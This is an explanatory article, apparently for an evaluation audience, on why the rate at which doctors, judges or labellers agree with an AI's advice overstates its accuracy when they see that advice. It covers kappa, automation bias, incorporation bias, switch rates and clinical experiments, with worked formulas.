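# Why agreement with human decisions is a contaminated metric when humans see the AI's advice

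## What does it mean to score an AI by how often people agree with it?

Organisations that build or buy AI systems often test them by comparing their recommendations with what people decide. They measure how good the AI is by the share of cases in which a doctor, judge or data labeller decides as it recommended. The method takes little extra work, since people are making those decisions anyway. But it is less reliable when they see the recommendation before deciding, because the recommendation can influence their decision.

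Suppose an AI reads the record of a patient who has HIV and a cryptococcal infection, a dangerous fungal disease. It proposes starting antiretroviral drugs, the normal treatment for HIV, straight away. The doctor on duty finds this sensible and signs it. The hospital's software records a match, which counts toward a monthly figure for how often the AI was correct. But *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicts that doctors will make mistakes by following an AI, and gives starting antiretrovirals too early in such a patient as an example. So the software may have counted a wrong treatment as correct. Even if the treatment was right, the signature doesn't show whether the doctor would have chosen it without the AI.

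### Agreement, acceptance and kappa

The *agreement rate*, also called concordance, is the share of cases in which the human's recorded decision matches the AI's recommendation. The definition doesn't specify whether the human saw the recommendation, so the same term covers two quite different measurements. A hospital can compute one by running the AI on last year's charts, written by doctors who had never heard of it, and the other from the AI's proposals that doctors saw and signed this month.

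The *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed recommendations that people adopt, and the *override rate* is the share that they reject or change. If those are the only options, the two add up to 100 per cent. Both rates apply only when the person saw the advice, so they leave out cases in which the AI proposed nothing. If a prescribing system raises no alert and the doctor spots no problem either, an agreement rate can count a match even though the log contains no acceptance. Someone also has to define a match. If a doctor keeps the proposed drug but halves the dose, a rule in the software determines whether that counts as an acceptance or an override.

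Raw percentages are also hard to interpret because some matches happen by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) discusses a task in which 95 per cent of the items belong to one category. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 per cent of the items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90 per cent is slightly worse than chance.

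Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Aₑ is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items the first rater put in that category times the share the second rater put there. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If a clinic's doctors approve 95 per cent of prescriptions, an AI that approves every one has an agreement rate of 95 per cent and a kappa of zero.

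In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so the observed agreement, Aₒ, is 0.7. Coder A uses the label "statement" 30 times and coder B uses it 40 times, so the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.54. Kappa is about 0.35.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for influence, because its chance term assumes that the two raters work independently. Suppose coder B in the example sees A's labels first and adopts them in half of the cases of each kind where B would have disagreed. The 30 disagreements fall to 15 and observed agreement rises to 0.85, while expected agreement rises only from 0.54 to 0.56. Kappa therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.66, just short of the 0.67 that computational linguists have treated as an acceptable level, although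 B understands the utterances no better than before. If B copied every label, kappa would be 1.

### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of an agreement score is to report accuracy. A company announces that its system agrees with doctors in a high percentage of cases, and readers take this as the percentage of cases the system gets right.

People also use agreement to decide whether an AI may act with less supervision. If reviewers override almost nothing, the review looks like a waste of their time, and a hospital or regulator may let the system handle routine cases alone. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals raises this choice. A low override rate does mean that removing the reviewers would change few decisions, but this is true whether the AI is nearly always right or the reviewers have stopped reading.

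The third use of agreement is as a training signal. Developers can train a model on accepted recommendations as examples of good output and overridden ones as examples of bad output. The model then learns to produce recommendations that doctors approve after reading them, and being persuasive helps with that as well as being right. The data don't include what the doctors would have decided without seeing the recommendation.

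### Why advice changes the decision

All three uses depend on a distinction that the log doesn't record. The *unadvised decision* is what a person decides, or would have decided, on a case without seeing the AI's recommendation. The *advised decision* is what the person decides after seeing it. In the opening case, the hospital has only the doctor's advised decision. This matters if the two decisions sometimes differ, and two lines of research, one from psychology and one from aviation, give reasons to expect that they do.

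In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring*, the tendency of a value seen beforehand to pull a later judgement towards it. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who started from 10 and 45 per cent among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

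The wheel carried no information about Africa, and the participants had seen it spin. An AI's recommendation usually carries some information about the patient, so a sensible doctor will often move towards it. The AI case is harder to judge because some of that movement is reasonable updating and some is anchoring, and the recorded decision looks the same either way.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, even when it is wrong. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, studied pilots in simulated flights and described people using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

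People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, defines an error of *commission* as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An error of *omission* is failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. In one of the studies, students monitored flight instruments with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't, but on average they still followed nearly four of its six wrong directives. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports both kinds of error in medicine, where a doctor may act on a false drug alert or miss a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared.

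When a person follows a wrong recommendation (a commission error), the log records the recommendation as accepted, and the agreement score credits the AI for its mistake. When a person misses a problem because the AI failed to flag it (an omission error), the error usually isn't logged, but a score that includes cases without an alert will count it as a match and credit the AI as well.

### Incorporation bias

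Researchers who evaluate medical tests had already met the same problem by the 1970s. They compare the test with a *reference standard*, the answer treated as correct when a test or an AI is scored. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that this comparison assumes the standard is always right, so every disagreement counts against the test. Anything that pulls the standard towards the test therefore makes the test look better. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test may seem to work better than it does unless researchers read the test and establish the true diagnosis independently of each other.

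*Incorporation bias* occurs when the test being evaluated helps to set the reference standard it is judged against. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) shows that this inflates both sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). In the paper's clearest example, a study reported how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin level.

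The bias can also arise when experts see a test's result while deciding who has the disease. Kohn and colleagues count this as incorporation bias too, while others, including Pavlou and colleagues, call it diagnostic review bias. In one study of a blood test for heart failure, two cardiologists decided from the charts which patients had the disease. They did not know the blood test's result, but they did see the chest x-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. According to Kohn and colleagues, this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' judgement. The study therefore evaluated the blood test properly but not the x-ray, and the only difference was which results the cardiologists had seen.

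Pavlou and colleagues describe a design still closer to the signed treatment. The study evaluated scans for detecting faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. Its reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. The hospital's monthly figure has the same design, with an AI's proposal in place of the scan and a signature in place of the operation. Pavlou and colleagues find the choice of reference standard defensible in that study because no independent standard existed, and they note that its investigators admitted the sensitivity might be too high.

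Kohn and colleagues say that a study judging a test against the treating doctor's diagnosis shows how well the test predicts that diagnosis, which tells us more about how doctors think than about the test. Likewise, if doctors see an AI's recommendation before deciding, their rate of agreement shows how well the recommendation predicts what they will sign.

The problem is, if anything, worse for AI than for a blood test. A laboratory supplies a number, which the doctor still has to turn into a decision. AI systems, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, supply interpretations and diagnostic suggestions, which enter the doctor's deliberation directly. With one click, a doctor can enter an AI's proposed treatment unchanged in the treatment box, which isn't possible with a troponin level.

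Medical researchers have begun to check for this problem when they report and review AI studies. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (2026), a reporting guideline, asks researchers to state whether the people who interpreted the reference standard knew the AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* (2026), a review of AI for heart ultrasound, checked each study for AI-specific faults, including "label circularity".

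### Independent, or right?

Two questions about the doctor's signature are easy to run together. Did the doctor reach the decision independently of the AI? And was the decision correct? Each can have either answer, whatever the answer to the other:

| | The treatment was right | The treatment was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor would have ordered it anyway** | Both got it right separately | Both made the same mistake separately |
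| **The doctor came over to it on seeing the proposal** | The AI corrected the doctor | The AI misled the doctor |

The log records a match in all four cases. Hiding the AI's proposal from the doctor would prevent the matches in the bottom row, but not those in the top right, where doctor and AI share an error, perhaps because the AI learned from the records of doctors who made it. Artstein and Poesio note that two human coders can likewise share a prejudice and both be wrong, so good agreement doesn't guarantee that their labels are true.

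A decision can be influenced by an AI and still be right. Sánchez describes two ways of relying on an AI. In one, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale and doesn't claim to have observed two kinds of clinician. The first way could well produce better decisions than the clinician would make alone, but those decisions would still not be independent of the AI.

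Anyone who sets a reference standard therefore faces a trade-off. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, describes it for a panel of experts who must decide which patients have the disease. If the panel sees the scans under study, the scans' measured accuracy may be falsely high, but without them the panel may lack the information it needs to reach the right diagnosis. The panel could instead record an opinion without the scans, then see them and give a final verdict. The METRIC investigators judged that this would take too much time and staff for a trial of their size.

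## How far does seeing the AI's advice change what people decide?

To measure the effect of the AI's advice, researchers need decisions made both with and without it. A hospital's log contains only decisions made with advice, but an experiment can supply both. Researchers either ask people to judge the same cases before and after seeing the advice, or show the advice to only some people or on only some cases. In the first design, recording an initial judgement may itself change how people respond to the advice.

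### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, such as a percentage, a dose or a forecaster's probability, researchers often express the effect as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue sample and estimates that 40 per cent of its cells are tumour cells. The pathologist then sees an AI's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 45. That is a move of 5 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 40 and 1 if they had adopted the AI's figure. A negative weight means that the person moved away from the advice. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

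Giving advice a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Moving about halfway towards it is generally reasonable if the adviser is honest and has reached an opinion independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, compared with about 45 per cent for advice from algorithms and 54 per cent for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. These figures suggest that people don't discount machine advice more heavily than human advice, but they don't prove that people prefer it, because the studies used different tasks.

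Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated it again for the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning that on average the experts moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's.

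That figure comes from a variant of the formula, which divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the pathologist who started at 40 had gone down to 30 after seeing the AI's 60, the ordinary weight would be −0.5 and the variant would be 0.25. The variant therefore counts a move away from the AI as partial reliance on it. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same number, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided to measure this variation.

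The researchers also fitted a regression that accounts for the direction of each change. It predicted each final estimate from the expert's own first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's figure (weight 0.44). Even 0.44 may somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because a second look at an image can correct a poor first guess. If the AI is roughly right, the corrected guess will land nearer the AI's figure whether or not the expert has seen it. But the experts also shifted towards the AI's figure, though less strongly, when it was worse than their own, and a second look would not easily explain that.

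### From a shifted estimate to a changed decision

Agreement rates usually count matches between yes-or-no decisions, and a shift in an estimate changes such a decision only if the estimate crosses a threshold. For example, one method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist starts at 20 per cent, sees an AI's estimate of 40 and moves halfway, the new estimate is 30 and the sample qualifies. If the pathologist starts at 10 and the AI's estimate is 30, moving halfway gives 20 and the sample still doesn't qualify. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of all disagreements will disappear.

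The *switch rate* is more useful for understanding an agreement rate. It is the share of cases where a person would have disagreed with the AI without advice, but seeing the advice leads them to adopt the AI's decision.

In the pathology experiment, 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI crossed the 25 per cent line to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The AI still reduced the mean error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the experts could take their time. An agreement score would count all 67 changes in the AI's favour, including the 38 new mistakes.

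*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures closer to a switch rate. The researchers showed 420 American primary care physicians a description of a patient with symptoms of depression or ADHD. Each physician first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for treatment, meaning an antidepressant or a referral. The physician then read about an AI tool, saw a recommendation from it that the researchers had assigned at random, and made a final decision. The table gives the share who changed their minds.

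| Physician's first view | AI recommended no treatment | AI recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a good candidate** | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| **Good candidate** | 21.6% | 4.5% |

When the AI disagreed with a physician's first view, two thirds of physicians switched if it recommended treatment, but only about a fifth switched if it recommended holding back, even though the tool and the kind of doctor were the same.

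Some physicians changed their minds even though the AI had agreed with them, including 18.2 per cent of those who had first decided against treatment. If the same share of the physicians whom the AI advised to treat after they had decided against it would have changed anyway, the advice accounts for about 48 of the 67 percentage points. The effect may be smaller still, because an AI that agrees with people probably stops some of them from reconsidering. A further group that saw no recommendation would have shown how many physicians change their minds unprompted. The estimates are also imprecise. Physicians who had decided against treatment had nine times the odds of changing when the AI recommended it as when the AI agreed with them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 28.9.

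Ryan and colleagues then asked the physicians whether they would have decided differently without the AI. In the group where two thirds had switched to treatment, only 27 per cent said yes. The researchers suggest that the others were either unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it, perhaps because they were worried about legal liability. An organisation that asks its doctors whether the AI swayed them may therefore greatly underestimate its influence.

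### When the advice is wrong

When an AI is right, people who follow it blindly usually make the same decision as people who check it carefully. Several research teams have therefore planted wrong advice and counted how many people followed it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category suggested by an AI. The AI was in fact simulated, so the researchers controlled when it was wrong. It was right on the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

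Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent even among very experienced ones.

The researchers did not compare these readings with readings made without the AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the numbers do not measure a fall from unaided performance. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. If they would have scored 60 per cent alone, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. Separating harm from help matters less for an agreement rate than for patients, because right and wrong suggestions both move the radiologist's reading towards the AI's.

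The size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings affected no patients. The frequent errors could also have made the radiologists suspicious, so a system that is nearly always right might influence them more. The experiment can't show whether this is true because it used only one error rate.

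In Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), about 450 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They first judged two cases without AI and were right 73 per cent of the time, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). They then saw six cases with an AI's predictions. In three of these, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

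The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the x-ray the model had used. For the biased model, this image could reveal that the prediction relied on something irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the image had good reason to disregard the prediction. But the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, Healthcare Dive reports, and that difference was not statistically significant.

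Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily stop faulty advice from affecting their reasoning. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial, which Sánchez reviews, with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, while the other group's suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six cases. The physicians were free to ignore the model, but those who received the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that the course didn't remove this effect, but it can't show whether the course reduced it, because every participant had taken it.

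People may follow advice they don't much trust. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 21 short cases to each of 68 participants (59 nurses and nine physicians). Each case appeared with an AI's recommendation, and participants accepted or rejected it and rated how much they trusted it. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average, but they still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones.

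Participants in the experiment accepted 942 of 1,428 recommendations, or 66 per cent, but only 10 of every 21 recommendations, or 48 per cent, were correct. Using the acceptance rate as a measure of the AI's accuracy would therefore overestimate it by 18 percentage points, even though participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right. They never judged the cases without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this gap came from the AI's influence. Some participants may not have known the right answer and would have made the same mistake alone.

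These experiments all concern advice that people could see, but an AI can also affect a decision by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The experiment was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that readers can take the absence of a prompt as advice that the image is clear.

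### Influence that accuracy doesn't reveal

In the experiments with planted errors, the AI's influence lowers people's accuracy. But Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give a reason to doubt that an organisation can rule out influence by checking that its staff are as accurate with the AI as without it.

The study's participants were 290 members of the public in the UK. They had to decide whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words, some of which were misleading clues. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation.

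Benk and Miller analysed the answers with *signal detection theory*, which separates two things that accuracy runs together. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell a real theme from a false one. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. Both follow from the hit rate H (the share of real themes that the person accepts) and the false alarm rate F (the share of false themes that the person accepts):

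sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A lower criterion means the person says yes on weaker evidence.

The criterion can move without changing accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the themes are real, and a person working alone accepts 72 per cent of the real ones and 18 per cent of the false ones, which makes them right 77 per cent of the time. With a recommendation on the screen, the same person accepts 82 per cent of the real themes and 28 per cent of the false ones. Accuracy is still 77 per cent and sensitivity hasn't changed, but the criterion has dropped by 0.33, so the person misses fewer real themes and accepts more false ones.

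Benk and Miller found a drop of about that size, 0.34, in the group that received recommendations with explanations, compared with the group that worked alone. The drop was 0.19 with a bare recommendation and 0.21 with the exploration tools added. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group that worked alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any groups.

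So the recommendations changed which mistakes people made but not how accurate they were overall. In medicine, that could mean more unnecessary treatments and fewer missed diagnoses, a change that matters to patients even if accuracy stays the same. An organisation validating an AI should therefore treat equal accuracy with and without the advice as only weak evidence that people were deciding independently. However, the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, and it is unclear whether doctors' criteria would shift by similar amounts.

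### Advice that people underuse

There is also good evidence that people give algorithms too little weight. Researchers call a reluctance to use them *algorithm aversion*, and the opposite *algorithm appreciation*. If doctors largely ignored their AI's advice, they would agree with it about as often as if they had never seen it, so the agreement rate would be only slightly contaminated.

The strongest evidence for underuse comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025). In the study, 227 professional radiologists, most of them paid to take part, diagnosed chest x-rays from past patients. Each worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI reported a probability for each possible finding. Judged against a panel of five specialists,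 it was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it.

They didn't copy it. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average distance between the radiologist's probability and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, which left most of the gap in place. The researchers then estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the evidence from the AI and to their own. In simplified form, their model is:

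log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before advice)

The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that they don't, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own judgement.

Suppose a radiologist thinks that a finding is as likely as not, and the AI supplies evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. Perfect updating would take the radiologist from 50 to 90 per cent. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist stops at about 64 per cent. (The 0.26 applies to evidence on a logarithmic scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the pathologists' 0.51.)

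On average, the AI's advice didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy. Excess caution alone can't explain this, because the advice would still have helped a little. Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to another error: the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same x-ray. A radiologist who notices a shadow and then sees a raised probability from the AI may count the shadow twice. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. In about a fifth of the assessments, according to the researchers' model, the radiologists moved in the opposite direction from the one the combined evidence supported.

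This experiment was careful, and its results hardly depended on whether the radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy. It shows that automation bias is not universal, and that in some settings the bigger loss comes from people not using good advice. But it still doesn't make agreement a reliable measure of an AI's quality. The radiologists moved measurably closer to the AI without becoming more accurate, so a score based on that closeness would have improved only because they had seen its predictions.

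Other studies suggest that people underuse AI advice. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists relied little on an AI's advice. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and some of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions.

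Evidence from working clinics is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians received help from a chatbot called PreA before seeing a patient. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying which physicians had used PreA from their notes, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. These results count against the idea that doctors in real clinics simply copy what an AI writes. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot had no influence, because comparing whole groups can miss individual decisions that changed in different directions. Copying would also leave little trace in the notes if the chatbot mostly proposed what the physicians would have done anyway.

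### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

Experience seems to partly protect people from the AI's influence. In the researchers' model, the pathologists with over 15 years in the field had a weight of advice about 0.18 lower than those with under five. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who looked for abnormalities such as fractures in x-rays. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the students reported changing their minds 32.7 per cent of the time and the qualified staff 19.3 per cent. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among the students and 4.3 among the qualified staff, although these figures come from fewer than a hundred final answers.

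Benk and Miller found no such protection. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations lowered their criterion just as much. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because laypeople's knowledge of word puzzles isn't the same as years of professional practice. The results may also be compatible. An experienced radiologist can be harder to mislead because they recognize wrong answers, and still require less evidence than they otherwise would when the AI suggests something plausible.

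Time pressure made the experts in the pathology experiment follow the AI's advice more closely. For half of the images, they had a ten-second limit. Their average weight of advice was 0.54 with the limit and 0.48 without it. They went from right to wrong equally often in both conditions (19 times out of 280), but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and in some experiments people relied on automation less when time was short. A ten-second countdown also only approximates the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

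The direction of the advice can matter as much as who receives it. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, physicians were far more willing to follow a recommendation to treat than one to hold back. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow wrong suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Benk and Miller's participants became more willing to say that something was there. Three experiments on different tasks don't establish a general rule, but a hospital's AI may influence decisions more if it mostly recommends action than if it mostly recommends waiting.

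Developers often add explanations to help users check the AI's advice and catch errors, but explanations have a poor record of doing this, and they also give users a reason to believe the advice. They barely helped the clinicians who saw Jabbour and colleagues' biased model, and in Benk and Miller's experiment the group with explanations had the largest drop in criterion.

The influence of advice also doesn't depend on the adviser being a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Warnings about the limits of computers may therefore not address part of the problem, which is how people take advice when they are unsure.

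The AI's influence also changes as people get used to it. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and trust in it fell from about 4 to just over 3 on a 0-to-5 scale after each participant had seen no more than three examinations. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received recommendations lowered their criterion further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. A switch rate measured in the week an AI is introduced may be out of date a few months later, and an update to the AI could change the rate again.

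A hospital therefore cannot use a published figure to determine how much of its own agreement rate is due to the AI's influence. The 67 per cent and 22 per cent figures from Ryan and colleagues would lead to very different corrections, even though both come from the same experiment. The hospital would have to measure the switch rate with its own staff and cases, under its usual time pressure, and separately for each kind of recommendation its AI makes.

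## How much can the advice itself add to an agreement rate?

An organisation that knows its own switch rate, s, can work out what the advice does to its agreement score. It needs two more quantities. Blind agreement, G₀, is the share of cases in which people would have matched the AI without seeing its advice. The share of those matches that the advice undoes, because someone who would have agreed sees the recommendation and decides against it, is r. The agreement rate that the organisation observes is then

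G₁ = G₀(1 − r) + (1 − G₀)s

The first term counts the people who would have agreed anyway and still do. The second counts the people who would have disagreed but switched to the AI's answer after seeing it.

Researchers who study reliance on AI already use s, under several names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the "switch fraction" and defines it alongside the agreement rate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when their own answer is different. Under this definition, reliance is undefined when the two answers are the same.

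People who learn that an AI agrees with them have little reason to change their minds, so r = 0 is a sensible starting assumption. The formula then becomes G₁ = G₀ + (1 − G₀)s, where s is the share of disagreements that advice turns into agreements. Advice can therefore add at most 1 − G₀, the rate of disagreement without it. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two independent observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time already agree on 90.5 per cent of yes-or-no cases, so advice could add at most 9.5 percentage points. If each is right about 72 per cent of the time, they agree on about 60 per cent of cases, and advice could add up to 40 points.

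### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide whether patients need a treatment, and half of the patients need it. Each is right for 80 per cent of the patients who need it and 80 per cent of those who don't, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), so G₀ is 68 per cent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the same method to calculate how often people and image-recognition networks should agree by chance.

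Now the doctor sees the AI's recommendation first, and switches in half of the disagreements of each kind.

| Out of 100 cases | Without advice | With advice (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 64 | 72 |
| **Both wrong** | 4 | 12 |
| **Only the doctor right** | 16 | 8 |
| **Only the AI right** | 16 | 8 |
| **Agreement** | 68 | 84 |

The score has risen by 16 points, although the AI has not changed and the doctor is still right 80 per cent of the time.

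As with the two coders earlier, correcting for chance doesn't help. Chance agreement is 0.5 in both columns, so kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.68. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains why by proving that if one rater copies another's answer with probability p, and otherwise answers independently with the same overall mix of answers, kappa equals p.

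The same thing happens in a real court, on a smaller scale. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when it was hidden and 75.5 per cent when it was shown, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. Kappa, calculated from the same counts, rose from 0.30 to 0.43. If seeing the recommendation never moved the judge away from it, the switch rate (the share of would-be disagreements that became agreements) was about 19 per cent.

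### The same score at different accuracies

In the worked example the doctor was as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The agreement rate doesn't depend on that, but the doctor's accuracy does. There are 16 disagreements of each kind:

| Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Agreement | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 84% | 86.4% |
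| 50% | 50% | 84% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 73.6% |

So a score of 84 per cent is possible whether the advice helps the doctor a good deal or does real harm.

The top row looks more typical than the bottom one, though people are worse at telling correct advice from incorrect than in that row. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. They switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The AI was right in more of these disagreements (21 per cent of all cases, against 13 where it was wrong), so the overall switch rate was about 29 per cent. With these figures, the formulas give a rise in agreement from about 67 to 77 per cent, roughly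 twice the accuracy gain of some 4.5 points.

That average covers very different tasks, and a particular workplace can do worse. Among the pathologists described earlier, changes that moved an estimate across the treatment threshold towards the AI's advice introduced a mistake more often than they corrected one.

### Comparing two AIs

Perhaps the absolute score doesn't matter much, and a hospital only wants to know which of two systems is better. If people switch equally often for both, the ranking survives but the gap shrinks by the factor (1 − s):

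G₁(A) − G₁(B) = (1 − s) × [G₀(A) − G₀(B)]

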